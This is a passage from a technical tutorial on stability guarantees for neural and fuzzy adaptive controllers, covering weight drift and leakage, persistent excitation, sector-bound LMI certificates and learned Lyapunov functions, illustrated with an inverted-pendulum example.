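A fuzzy approximator with a constant cᵢ in the "then" part of each rule has the output Σᵢ hᵢ(x)cᵢ, where the hᵢ are the membership weights. This is Wᵀφ(x) with the constants as weights and the memberships as features, so the same proof applies and the update is cᵢ' = γx hᵢ(x). At 0.25 radians, the pendulum's rules "near" and "far" have membership weights 0.75 and 0.25, so the constant for "near" changes three times as fast as the constant for "far".

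Stability proofs for neural and fuzzy adaptive controllers appeared at about the same time. Sanner and Slotine (1992), in *Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control*, proved global stability for a controller with Gaussian features. Li-Xin Wang (1993), in *Stable adaptive fuzzy control of nonlinear systems*, proved that all signals stay bounded in a fuzzy version and gave a formula for the bounds. Wang's controller can directly include an expert's if–then rules, and good rules reduce the initial weight error in the Lyapunov function V. Ortega (1995), in *Some remarks on adaptive neuro-fuzzy systems*, pointed out that these stability proofs follow immediately from established adaptive systems theory. He also objected that a network or rule base loses much of its power as an approximator if only the output weights adapt.

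### Approximation error and weight drift

A finite network rarely matches f exactly. With k = 5 and ε = 0.5 the derivative becomes

dV/dt ≤ −5x² + 0.5|x| = −5|x|(|x| − 0.1),

so V certainly falls only while |x| exceeds 0.1. Inside this band V may rise, by up to 0.0125 per second, and since x is confined there, the rise has to come from the weights.

A small example shows the drift. Let f(x) = 2x + 0.5, and let the network have the single feature φ(x) = x. The true weight is 2 and the error is always 0.5. (A constant feature would absorb this particular error, but a real network always leaves some other one.) The closed loop and the update are

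x' = −(3 + ŵ)x + 0.5,  ŵ' = 10x².

The weight ŵ can only grow. It starts at its true value, 2, and reaches about 27 after an hour. Over the same hour the state x shrinks from 0.1 towards zero, so an operator watching only the state would see the controller improve. In continuous time nothing worse happens. But if the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, the loop becomes unstable once ŵ passes 35, after about two hours. The state then oscillates with growing swings, each of which raises the weight further.

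Lewis and co-workers met the same problem with robot arms. *Neural-Net Robot Controller* (Lewis, 1995) argued that standard backpropagation can give unbounded weights in closed loop. Backpropagation with x as its error signal is the plain law above. Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu (1996), in *Multilayer neural-net robot controller with guaranteed tracking performance*, therefore designed a controller for a multilayer network with a different tuning rule and no offline learning phase. The problem still comes up in new applications. *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) proves asymptotic stability for the plain law with a perfect approximator, but warns that a lasting residual may make the weights grow without bound.

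### Leakage and the ultimate bound

The common remedy is *leakage*, or σ-modification, a term that pulls the weights back towards zero:

Ŵ' = γ(xφ(x) − σŴ).

It adds σW̃ᵀŴ to dV/dt. Since Ŵ = W − W̃, this is at most σ|W|²/2 − σ|W̃|²/2, which is negative when the weight error is large. The approximation term satisfies x e(x) ≤ kx²/2 + ε²/(2k). Together,

dV/dt ≤ −cV + b,  c = min(k, σγ),  b = ε²/(2k) + σ|W|²/2.

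V is therefore at most b/c plus a term that decays exponentially. Because V includes x²/2, x is ultimately bounded, and the bound on |x| approaches √(2b/c) over time. With k = 5, ε = 0.5, σ = 0.1, γ = 10 and |W| = 2, c is 1 and b is 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.225, so the bound approaches about 0.67.

That bound on x is much weaker than the band's 0.1, and nearly all of it comes from the leakage. The 0.1 does not bound x, because the part of V due to the weight error can shift back to the state, so a state inside the band may leave it again. The corresponding bound on the weight error is 2.12, slightly worse than the error of 2 that a network with all weights at zero would have.

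Reducing σ alone does not tighten the bound on x, which rises to 0.95 at σ = 0.01 because c falls faster than b. For a fixed γ, no choice of σ gets the bound below |W|/√γ, which is 0.63 here. Raising the learning rate γ lowers the bound, to 0.12 at γ = 1000 and σ = 0.005. But the state and the weights then exchange V at about five oscillations per second for features of size 1, which may be too fast for the sensors and sampling.

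Several other rules also stop the drift:

- *e-modification* multiplies the leakage by |x|, so it fades as the error does.
- A *dead zone* stops the update while |x| is below a threshold. With the threshold at ε/k, one can show that x converges to the band |x| ≤ 0.1, but the designer has to know ε.
- *Projection* keeps Ŵ inside a ball that contains W, by removing the outward part of any update at the edge. Removing it cannot increase V, because W lies on the inner side.

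Applied to the example f(x) = 2x + 0.5, with γ = 10 and ŵ starting at zero, they settle as follows.

| Update rule | Designer must know | x settles at | Weight settles at (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | nothing | 0.167 | 0 |
| Plain law | nothing | slowly approaches 0 | grows without limit |
| Leakage, σ = 0.1 | nothing | 0.154 | 0.24 |
| e-modification, σ = 0.1 | nothing | 0.119 | 1.19 |
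| Dead zone of 0.1 | bound on the error | 0.100 | 2 |
| Projection to at most 3 | bound on the weight | 0.083 | 3 |

With leakage at this strength, the network performs only slightly better than no network. With the dead zone, the weight reaches its true value only because the zone's width happens to match the error exactly. Designers can also vary the leakage over time, as *L-Learning* (2026) does for robot tracking, because the plain law may oscillate strongly early in training, when the estimates are still poor.

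### When the weights do become correct

The pendulum's weight stopped at 7.1 because the pendulum stopped moving. To identify the weights, the motion has to keep exercising all the features. *Persistent excitation* makes this precise. There must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI  over every window from t to t + T,

where the inequality means that the left side minus αI has no negative eigenvalue. One instant supplies information about only one combination of the weights, so the window has to collect the others. With exact approximation, persistent excitation makes the weights converge exponentially to their true values.

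This condition fails when the controller holds the state constant. Once x has settled at zero, φ(x) stays at φ(0), and the integral determines only one combination of the weights, however long the window is. For the upright pendulum, sin θ tends to zero, and so does the integral. If the pendulum instead tracked θ = 0.5 sin t, the integral of sin²θ over each period would be about 0.74, and ŵ would converge to 9.81.

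As Patil explains, leakage gives the estimation problem a unique solution even if the data do not, but it biases that solution towards zero and does not make the observations more informative. *Concurrent learning* does better by storing past samples and replaying them, so the motion has to be informative only once. If the stored features satisfy Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ > 0, the replay adds a term to dV/dt that is negative for every nonzero weight error, which makes V a strict Lyapunov function. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) applies concurrent learning to deep networks, together with leakage and projection.

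Replay needs the value of f at each stored state, so it must estimate x', which is difficult with noisy sensors. *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) instead compares predicted and measured trajectories over short stored segments. Patil tested this method, NODE-CL, on four simulated machines from the DeepMind Control Suite. With noisy velocity measurements, it had the lowest median prediction error on three of them, while the error of replay with estimated derivatives grew up to eightfold. With clean data, it was best on the pendulum and within a factor of 1.6 of the best method on the cart-pole and a two-joint arm. These results concern identification, and the analysis assumes that another controller already keeps the motion bounded.

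Patil's online laws have only a weak guarantee when the motion is not exciting. In the sliding-window version, the ultimate bound on the weight error always exceeds the diameter of the ball assumed to contain the true weights, so it is no tighter than the bound projection already gives. Patil acknowledges that no law can do better without excitation. The proof does bound the average prediction error, to first order, and prediction error matters more for control than weight error.

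### Updating every layer

The cancellation worked because the output depends linearly on W, but the inner weights of a deep network affect the output nonlinearly. According to *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control* (2023), the classical results covered networks with one hidden layer. Later controllers for deep networks updated the output layer in real time by a Lyapunov-based law. They either retrained the inner layers in batches or updated those layers online by rules not derived from a stability proof. Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida then derived Lyapunov-based laws for all layers.

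The step that makes this possible is a Taylor expansion. Let Φ(x, θ) be the network with all its weights in one vector θ, and let Φ' contain its slopes with respect to those weights. Then

Φ(x, θ) − Φ(x, θ̂) = Φ'(x, θ̂)θ̃ + R,

where θ̃ is the weight error and the remainder R grows with its square. The first term has the old form, with Φ' in place of the features, and the update θ̂' = γ(Φ'ᵀx − σθ̂) cancels it. Backpropagation computes Φ' for any architecture, which is why the group could extend the method quickly. Patil, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-Based Deep Residual Neural Network (ResNet) Adaptive Control*, treated networks with shortcut connections and reported 64% better tracking and function approximation in simulation than with a fully connected network. *Lyapunov-Based Graph Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent in a team its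 own update, and *LyLA-Therm* (2025) adds random noise to the update so that the weights explore.

The remainder R does not cancel. It is harmless while the weight error is small compared with the feedback and leakage gains, but it can outweigh them when the weight error is large. All-layer proofs of this kind therefore hold only for a limited set of starting states and weights.

Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, applied the method to a transformer and tested it on a quadrotor. The transformer had one encoder and one decoder layer, received the last 20 states, targets and errors, and started from small random weights without pretraining. The drone followed a figure-of-eight 15 m long for 240 seconds, receiving commands about 20 times a second. The tracking error peaked at about 1.5 m, settled to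 between 0.1 and 0.3 m after ten seconds, and had a root mean square of 0.2175 m over the flight. Akbari and colleagues report no flight with the transformer switched off, so it is unclear how much the learning contributed.

Their theorem proves ultimate boundedness with a certain probability, since the model includes random disturbances. With the settings used in flight, however, the bound is very weak. Leakage is the only term in the proof that reduces the weight error, and its gain was σ = 10⁻⁶. With this gain, the weight limit of 10 and the learning rate of 0.02, the theorem gives a radius of more than 100 for the combined tracking and weight error. The proof also requires the remainder's contribution at that radius to stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷, which seems very unlikely for a transformer. The small error in flight is good evidence that the controller works on this drone, but the theorem does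 not explain it.

In *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026) present a method whose learning rule need not come from V. An optimiser trains a new neural controller during operation, and a separate rule determines when it may replace the old one, because switching between two stabilising controllers can itself destabilise a system. The authors bound how much each controller can amplify its input, and derive conditions on these gains under which the loop stays stable after any number of replacements. Training may stop early because stability does not require the new controller to be optimal.

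### Does the proof assume what it should prove?

Approximation theorems apply only on a bounded region. A network of Gaussian features on a grid outputs almost nothing far from the grid, so the error e(x) there is nearly all of f(x). The proof that x stays bounded uses |e(x)| ≤ ε, which holds only while x is in the region. Sun and Zou (2025), in *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation*, describe this circular argument as a dilemma in many published works, which prove that the state is bounded by assuming that it is. Papers often don't state the size of the region. Adding neurons then need not reduce the error bound, because the region may widen as the state moves.

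The objection applies to proofs that simply assume the state stays in the region where the approximation holds, but it can be met by restricting the starting states. Suppose the approximation holds for |x| ≤ 1, with the numbers used for leakage. Because V ≥ x²/2, the state cannot leave this region before V reaches 0.5. The approximation is valid until then, and at V = 0.5 the inequality dV/dt ≤ −V + 0.225 makes V fall, so a motion that starts with V ≤ 0.5 never leaves. If all the weights start at zero, the weight error contributes 4/20 = 0.2 to V, which leaves 0.3 for x²/2. Every start with |x| ≤ 0.77 then stays within |x| ≤ 1 and ends within |x| ≤ 0.67. This argument is not circular, but the designer needs a bound on |W|, and with γ = 1 instead of 10 no starting state would qualify.

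*Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) follows this plan for a recurrent network. The error starts in a set where the approximation holds, and the proof must show that it stays there. The starting condition must cover the weights as well as the state, because in the example a state at x = 1 moves outwards whenever W̃ᵀφ(x) + e(x) exceeds 5. Akbari and colleagues therefore restrict the combined error.

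Yu and Chen (2023), in *Event-Triggered Neural-Network Adaptive Control for Strict-Feedback Nonlinear Systems*, ask when a suitable region exists. They prove that the ideal weights of properly designed Gaussian-type networks can be arbitrarily small in norm. For example, copying each feature N times and splitting its weight equally among the copies divides |W| by √N. This shrinks the weight term in V, as a larger γ does. Their tracking result is still local.

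Sanner and Slotine's patent, *Stable adaptive neural network controller*, avoids the restriction by giving the controller a second mode. The network works alone in the normal operating range, and a sliding controller takes over outside a slightly larger one. In the one-state example, let the ranges be |x| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1.2. Outside the larger range the input is −5x − F(x) sign(x), where F(x) is a known upper bound on |f(x)|. The unknown f can never push the state outwards faster than F pushes it back, so a state at x = 10 returns to 1.2 within about 0.42 seconds. Between the two ranges, a factor m rises from 0 to 1 and blends the modes so that the controller does not chatter at the boundary. If the weight update also carries the factor 1 − m, the unknown terms still cancel and V falls wherever |x| > 0.1. The region now follows from the design, but the designer must know F. For the pendulum,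 F is easy to find because gravity's torque never exceeds 9.81 newton-metres.

In *A supervisory controller for fuzzy control systems that guarantees stability*, Wang (1994) adds a similar safeguard to a fuzzy controller. The safeguard acts only when the state reaches the boundary of the permitted set.

A *barrier Lyapunov function* builds the boundary into V. Replace x²/2 by ½ ln(1/(1 − x²)), which is close to x²/2 near zero and grows without limit as |x| approaches 1. The same derivation gives the update Ŵ' = γxφ(x)/(1 − x²) and

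dV/dt = (−5x² + x e(x))/(1 − x²).

V still falls for |x| > 0.1, and elsewhere it rises by at most 0.013 per second. V therefore stays finite at all times, so |x| never reaches 1. This holds for any start with |x| < 1, whatever the weights, whereas the quadratic V allowed only starts with |x| ≤ 0.77. The actuator must be able to deliver whatever input the fast-growing weights produce near the boundary, and the plain update used here would still need leakage or projection to keep the weights from drifting.

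Sun and Zou change the network's input instead. They split f(x) into f(x_d), its value on the desired trajectory, and the difference f(x) − f(x_d). The network approximates only f(x_d), and its input x_d is bounded because the designer chose it. A feedback term based on a known bound dominates the difference. The state can start anywhere, the network needs no noisy measurements, and the designer can compute the features in advance. With leakage in the update, the tracking error converges to a set whose size the designer can adjust. But the method relies heavily on the known bound. For the pendulum held upright, x_d is constant, so the network learns only the gravity torque at θ = 0, which is zero. The feedback term based on the bound 9.81|θ| provides all the stabilisation.

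## Trained networks with fixed weights: bounding each neuron

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, V needs no term for the weight errors. The remaining difficulty is the network's formula, which may contain hundreds of tanh or ReLU functions. One approach keeps V quadratic and replaces each neuron with inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. The proof then covers every function that obeys the inequalities, including the trained network. The fuzzy model treated sin θ the same way by letting the ratio sin θ/θ take any value between two extremes. Both methods produce a set of matrix inequalities.

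### One neuron on the pendulum

Take the single-neuron controller u = −20 tanh(z) with z = 0.6θ + 0.15ω. The curve w = tanh(z) lies between the lines w = 0 and w = z, so it obeys a *sector bound* with slopes α = 0 and β = 1:

(w − αz)(βz − w) ≥ 0.

This bound is too loose for the pendulum because it also allows w = 0, where the motor does nothing. Limiting z to a smaller range gives a tighter bound. If z stays within ±0.5, tanh(z)/z is at least tanh(0.5)/0.5 = 0.924. The neuron then acts as a gain k between 0.924 and 1, and the controller is u = −k(12θ + 3ω).

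Let V = 5.57θ² + 2θω + ω², which corresponds to P = [[5.57, 1], [1, 1]]. The largest sublevel set on which |z| ≤ 0.5 is V ≤ 3.74, and it reaches tilts of 0.90 radians, or 52 degrees. Up to that tilt, s = sin θ/θ lies between 0.869 and 1. The closed loop is therefore ω' = −aθ − bω, with a = 12k − 9.81s and b = 0.1 + 3k, and

dV/dt = −2aθ² + (11.14 − 2a − 2b)θω − 2(b − 1)ω².

For a > 0 and b > 1, this is negative at every nonzero state exactly when 4a(b − 1) > (5.57 − a − b)². At any fixed state, dV/dt is linear in k and s, so it is largest at one of the four combinations of their extreme values.

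| k | s | a | b | 4a(b − 1) | (5.57 − a − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.19 | 3.10 | 18.4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.869 | 3.47 | 3.10 | 29.2 | 1.01 |
| 0.924 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.87 | 9.6 | 2.01 |
| 0.924 | 0.869 | 2.57 | 2.87 | 19.2 | 0.02 |

All four cases pass, so every motion that starts with V ≤ 3.74 stays in that set and converges to upright. The worst case also shows that V at least halves every 2.3 seconds, a rate that the energy argument could not give. The energy argument covered every starting state, but it relied on the pendulum's mechanical structure, which the ellipse argument does not depend on.

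### Widening the bounds

A wider range for z admits a larger sublevel set but lowers the smallest gain that the proof must allow for.

| Range of z | Smallest k | Set certified with P = [[5.57, 1], [1, 1]] | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.980 | V ≤ 0.94 | 0.45 rad |
| ±0.5 | 0.924 | V ≤ 3.74 | 0.90 rad |
| ±0.65 | 0.879 | V ≤ 6.32 | 1.18 rad |
| ±0.7 | 0.863 | none | |

With this P, the proof fails once the range passes ±0.67, but a different P allows a wider range. With P = [[4.4, 1.3], [1.3, 1]] and a range of ±0.8, the test certifies a set that reaches tilts of 1.69 radians, which is past horizontal. But at ±0.84, the smallest k falls below 9.81/12 = 0.8175. The bounds then include a linear controller too weak to hold the pendulum up, so no function V of any form can pass the test, even though the real network still works.

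Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, describe the same trade-off for large networks. They suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the range that gives the largest ellipse.

### The matrix inequality for a whole network

Checking every combination of extreme gains becomes impractical as the network grows, since 64 neurons already give 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Yin and colleagues instead use one unknown multiplier per neuron. Their method applies to a discrete-time linear plant, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), and has four steps.

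The first step is to separate the activation functions from the rest of the network. Let v contain the inputs to all activation functions in all layers, and let w contain their outputs. Then u and v are linear functions of x and w, plus constants from the biases, and the only nonlinear relation is wᵢ = φ(vᵢ) for each neuron.

Second, they choose a range for the first layer's inputs and pass it through the network layer by layer to get a range for every neuron. Each range gives a pair of slopes αᵢ and βᵢ. They centre each sector on the neuron's value at the equilibrium, so the target need not be at zero.

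Third, they look for a positive definite P and multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for every nonzero pair (x, w), where x⁺ is the next state and both x and w are measured from their equilibrium values. The inequality treats w as free, as if the neurons could output anything. The left side is a quadratic form in (x, w), so this is a single LMI with one row for each state and each neuron, linear in P and the λᵢ. For the real network the sum is never negative, and V must therefore decrease.

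Fourth, every state in the ellipse V ≤ 1 must keep the inputs to the first-layer neurons within their chosen ranges. If Wᵢ is the row of weights into neuron i and rᵢ is the half-width of its range, the condition is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ rᵢ², which a solver can also handle as an LMI. The bounds then hold for any state in the ellipse, so V falls and the next state is also in the ellipse.

The same construction works for the pendulum in continuous time, with dV/dt in place of the difference. With λ = 1000, the expression dV/dt + 1000(w − 0.924z)(z − w) is negative for every nonzero (θ, ω, w) at both extreme values of s. For one neuron, the multiplier test is no more conservative than checking the extreme gains. For many neurons it may be more conservative, but a computer can solve the resulting problem.

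Yin and colleagues tested two controllers that they had trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. One controlled a 0.15 kg pendulum on a 0.5 m rod, using a motor that could deliver at most 0.7 newton-metres, slightly less than gravity's largest torque. They wrote θ − sin θ and the motor's saturation as sector-bounded functions too, so one LMI covered the plant, the motor and the network. The certified ellipse lies within tilts of 0.73 radians. The other controller had to keep a car in its lane at 28 m/s, with four states and an error of up to 10% in the steering actuator.

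### ReLU neurons and constraints that link them

ReLU has the same global slope bounds as tanh, 0 and 1, but narrowing the input range does not always tighten them. If the neuron's input at the equilibrium is 1 and the range runs from −1 to 3, the chords from the equilibrium point have slopes between 0.5 and 1. If the range stays above 0, the neuron is exactly linear. But if the input at the equilibrium is 0, every range around it contains the kink, and the bounds remain 0 and 1. This happens to every neuron in a network without biases whose target is x = 0. The output w = 0 then satisfies all the sector bounds, so V has to decrease even with the controller switched off. No choice of P and λ can achieve this for an unstable plant such as the upright pendulum.

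Constraints that link neurons can remove the problem. The linear controller u = −12θ − 3ω is also a ReLU network with two neurons, w₁ = ReLU(z) and w₂ = ReLU(−z), because u = −20(w₁ − w₂). Besides the sector bounds, the two outputs satisfy

w₁(w₁ − z) = 0,  w₂(w₂ + z) = 0,  w₁w₂ ≥ 0,  (w₁ − z)(w₂ + z) ≥ 0.

Setting both outputs to zero now violates the last inequality unless z = 0. Combining all four constraints gives (w₁ − w₂ − z)² ≤ −w₁w₂ ≤ 0, so w₁ − w₂ must equal z. This recovers the linear controller exactly, so the quadratic V from the hand calculation applies again.

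*Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) builds on constraints of this type and notes that ReLU neurons also satisfy other quadratic constraints. The complete set for N neurons requires 2^N *copositivity* conditions, each requiring a quadratic form to be nonnegative for all vectors with nonnegative entries. This is feasible only for a handful of neurons.

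Other constraints link the same neuron at different times. Between two time steps, a tanh neuron's output changes by no more than its input does. If the input stays within ±0.5, the output changes by at least 0.786 times as much, the smallest slope of tanh in that range. Yin and colleagues added such constraints to the car example. The largest range for which the test still passed rose from 0.67 to 1.4, and at a range of 0.6 the certified ellipse had about 1.85 times the volume. These constraints require V to also depend on one stored quantity per neuron. With 4 states and 64 neurons, P grows from 10 unknown entries to 2,346.

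Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, combine both ideas and link different ReLU neurons across several time steps. They tested the constraints on a loop with two neurons and bounded its gain, the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size. The table compares their constraints with ones that use only the neurons' slopes.

| Past steps included | Bound with ReLU constraints | Bound with slope constraints |
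|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.02 | 14.22 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.70 |

The solver took 0.46 seconds for the first ReLU bound and 1.34 seconds for the last. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that including more steps never makes the bound worse. The experiment is too small to show how the method scales.

### Exact descriptions and sums of squares

A ReLU output y = max(0, z) is the only number that satisfies

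y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

These polynomial conditions describe the neuron exactly, and *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) uses them in place of sector bounds. The plant may be any discrete-time polynomial system. A solver searches for a polynomial V whose decrease condition can be written as a sum of squares plus multiples of the neurons' polynomials, which again leads to LMIs.

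Korda lets V depend on the neurons' outputs as well as on the state. For example, let x⁺ = −0.25x + u with u = −1.75 ReLU(x). Positive states go to −2x and negative ones to −0.25x, so a trajectory starting at 1 goes through −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25, halving every two steps. No function V = px² with p > 0 decreases at every step, because it quadruples from 1 to −2. But V = x² + 8w², with w = ReLU(x), equals 9x² for positive states and x² for negative ones, so its values along this trajectory are 9, 4, 2.25, 1 and 0.56. The extra term makes V piecewise quadratic, with the pieces meeting where the network's slope changes.

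Korda proves that, even with the exact description, no algorithm can decide for every linear plant with a ReLU controller whether the loop is globally asymptotically stable. The proof uses the identity sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 to turn a linear system with saturation into a ReLU loop, and stability of saturated linear systems was already known to be undecidable. So no formula can compute in advance how high the degree of the polynomials must be, and a failed search at one degree does not show whether a search at the next will succeed.

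In Korda's experiments on random linear plants with random ReLU networks, the lowest degree was always enough. With a quadratic V, the solver found a certificate for every stable loop. A loop with 10 states and 500 neurons took 59 seconds on a laptop. These examples were probably easier than real ones, since Korda scaled the plants to be stable without any control. The networks therefore had nothing to stabilise, and this is the only case where even plain sector bounds might work with ReLU neurons.

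tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so it has no exact description of this kind. A designer who has not yet trained the network can choose a similar function that does:

- Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, propose 4x/(x² + 4). It follows tanh near zero and satisfies a single polynomial equation, but it falls back towards zero when the input exceeds 2.
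- Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, propose cx/√(1 + c²x²), which keeps rising towards 1 as tanh does. It needs one extra variable per neuron.

Detailleur and colleagues also extend Korda's method to recurrent networks and correct a weakness in its regional version. Korda's global conditions require only that V be nonnegative and decrease. These conditions are not enough on a limited region, as Detailleur and colleagues show with the unstable system x⁺ = 2x. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is nonnegative and decreases at every nonzero state with |x| ≤ 1/2. For example, it drops from 2.81 to 1.8 when the state moves from 0.5 to 1. V decreases because it has a peak at the equilibrium instead of a minimum, and the state is moving away from the equilibrium.

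Earlier regional tests avoided the problem by allowing only simple forms such as V = xᵀPx. Detailleur and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first uses a larger family of functions, including functions of the neuron outputs, in which every term has its minimum at the equilibrium. The second allows V to have any form but requires, in the same optimisation, that the region be forward invariant. This second optimisation isn't convex, so their algorithm starts with a small ellipse computed from the linearised loop and alternates between two convex problems, neither of which can shrink the region.

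They tried this on a plant with two states, the second of which obeys x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u), with the input limited to ±1. Once |x₂| reaches 2, its 5% growth per step is at least as large as the most the input can subtract, so no controller can stabilise the plant globally. The controller was a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 samples from a *model predictive controller*, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. After training, they adjusted the output layer to make the origin an equilibrium. The algorithm stopped after seven rounds, and the certified region was smaller than the set of states on which the model predictive controller can operate.

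The computation used a sparse selection of polynomials up to degree six. The conditions for this network involve about 30 variables, and a full sixth-degree polynomial in 30 variables needs a matrix with 5,456 rows. Raising the degree is therefore practical only for very small networks.

### Network sizes and when to use this method

| Source | Plant | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Pendulum, 2 states | 2 layers of 32 tanh | Ellipse within 0.73 rad |
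| Yin and colleagues | Car, 4 states | 2 layers of 32 tanh | Ellipse valid for 10% actuator error |
| Korda | Stable linear, 10 states | 1 layer of 500 ReLU | Global, 59 s |
| Korda | Stable linear, 10 states | 30 layers of 20 ReLU | Global, 16 s |
| Korda | Stable linear, 50 states | 1 layer of 10 ReLU | Global, 46 s |
| Detailleur and colleagues | Saturated linear, 2 states | 2 layers of 5 ReLU | Region of polynomial shape |
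| Vahedi Noori and colleagues | Linear, 4 states | 2 ReLU | Global, gain at most 1.14, 1.3 s |

Korda's solution times don't include the software's preparation of the problem, which sometimes took longer than solving it. With 50 states and 100 neurons, preparation took more than two hours.

Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* that solving these inequalities takes a lot of computation for networks with many neurons, that the solvers are prone to numerical problems, and that the certified regions are generally conservative. The pendulum supports the last point, since its ellipse covers tilts of 52 degrees while the region of attraction is the whole plane. For large networks or strongly nonlinear plants, a neural network trained as the Lyapunov function can fit the region of attraction more closely.

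The method suits plants that are nearly linear, because each nonlinear term in the plant adds another sector that the proof must cover in full. Special structure can further reduce the computation the test needs. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) studies loops whose states never become negative, such as concentrations or queue lengths. It uses a quadratic V with local sector bounds, but a weighted sum of the states, which has one unknown per state, can also serve as V for such systems.

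Its main advantage is that the same test can cover errors in the model. If the pendulum's mass m is uncertain, the coefficients become a = 12k/m − 9.81s and b = (0.1 + 3k)/m. Adding the extreme values of 1/m to those of k and s gives eight cases instead of four, and all of them pass for masses between 0.5 and 1.05 kg. The same P and the same set V ≤ 3.74 are therefore valid for every mass in that range. Yin and colleagues treat model errors more generally with *integral quadratic constraints*, which are inequalities on the accumulated inputs and outputs of an unknown component. These constraints can also describe time delays and neglected dynamics.

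Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, let the network vary too. Their controller is a linear gain plus a neural correction, and their stability test covers every correction whose output changes by at most L times the change in its input. They treat the plant's nonlinearity and its varying parameters as one bounded disturbance, assuming that the parameters do not move the equilibrium. Training can then change the weights without solving an LMI at each update, as long as the correction stays within the bound L.

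For the pendulum, the hand calculation gave dV/dt ≤ −2.74θ² − 2.56ω² on V ≤ 4.29. A network correction of at most L times the distance from upright adds at most 2.83L(θ² + ω²) to this bound, so the whole set stays certified for any network with L ≤ 0.9. That limit is small compared with the linear gain of 12 on the angle, because the bound must allow for a correction that pushes in the worst direction at every state. *Incremental* constraints, which compare a neuron's outputs at any two inputs, keep more information about the network. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses them to design controllers through LMIs for plants in which the input multiplies the state, though the resulting conditions are somewhat conservative.

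## Learning a Lyapunov function together with the controller

A neural Lyapunov function can fit the region of attraction more closely than a quadratic one, and training it together with the controller lets each adapt to the other. Training uses finitely many states, so the trained pair is only a candidate until a separate check has covered every state in the region.

### A loss made of violations

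Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is zero when the Lyapunov conditions hold at the sampled states and positive otherwise. In the method that Chang, Roohi and Gao presented in 2019, each sampled state x contributes

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x))),

and a further term, V(0)², pulls V towards zero at the target. Gradient descent then changes the weights of V and of the controller π in the direction that reduces the average.

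For the pendulum with the controller fixed at −12θ − 3ω, training can start from a poor candidate, V = θ² + ω². At θ = 0.5 and ω = −0.1, the pendulum is speeding up on its way back to upright, and V rises by 0.097 per second. The candidate can be written as pθ² + 2qθω + ω², with p = 1 and q = 0. At this state, the derivative of dV/dt is 2θω = −0.1 with respect to p and 2(ω² + θω') = −0.97 with respect to q. A gradient descent step of size 0.2 gives p = 1.02 and q = 0.19. The new V falls at every speed for tilts up to 42 degrees, whereas the original V rose at some speed for every nonzero tilt.

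A search beyond 42 degrees finds another violation at θ = 1 and ω = −0.57, where V rises by 0.45 per second. A second step of the same size gives p = 1.25 and q = 0.85, and V now falls for tilts up to 70 degrees. This cycle of training, searching for violations and training on them is called *counterexample-guided training*. If the controller is also trainable, training updates its weights with the same loss. In dV/dt, the torque is multiplied by the slope of V in ω, so gradient descent shifts the torque in the direction that lowers V.

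The loss has no term for the size of the certified set, so nothing in the training favors a larger one. The largest sublevel set inside the 70-degree strip has an area of 3.3, half that of the ellipse from the hand calculation. A network could even reach zero loss by shrinking the certified set to almost nothing. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore chooses states that the set should contain and adds a penalty for each one where V exceeds the certified level. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead draws random states and adds a penalty whenever too small a fraction of them lies inside the set.

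### Output formulas that make V positive

A suitable output formula makes two of the three Lyapunov conditions hold for any weights. With g as the raw network and the target at zero, Yang and colleagues use

V(x) = |g(x) − g(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, R is a trainable matrix and ε is a small positive number. Both terms vanish at the target. The first is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere else because εI + RᵀR is invertible. Only the decrease condition is left for the training and the final check. The formula has kinks, which do no harm in discrete time. For harder problems, Yang and colleagues also allow a plain quadratic V with the matrix εI + RᵀR, which is less flexible but often easier to train.

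### What changed after 2019

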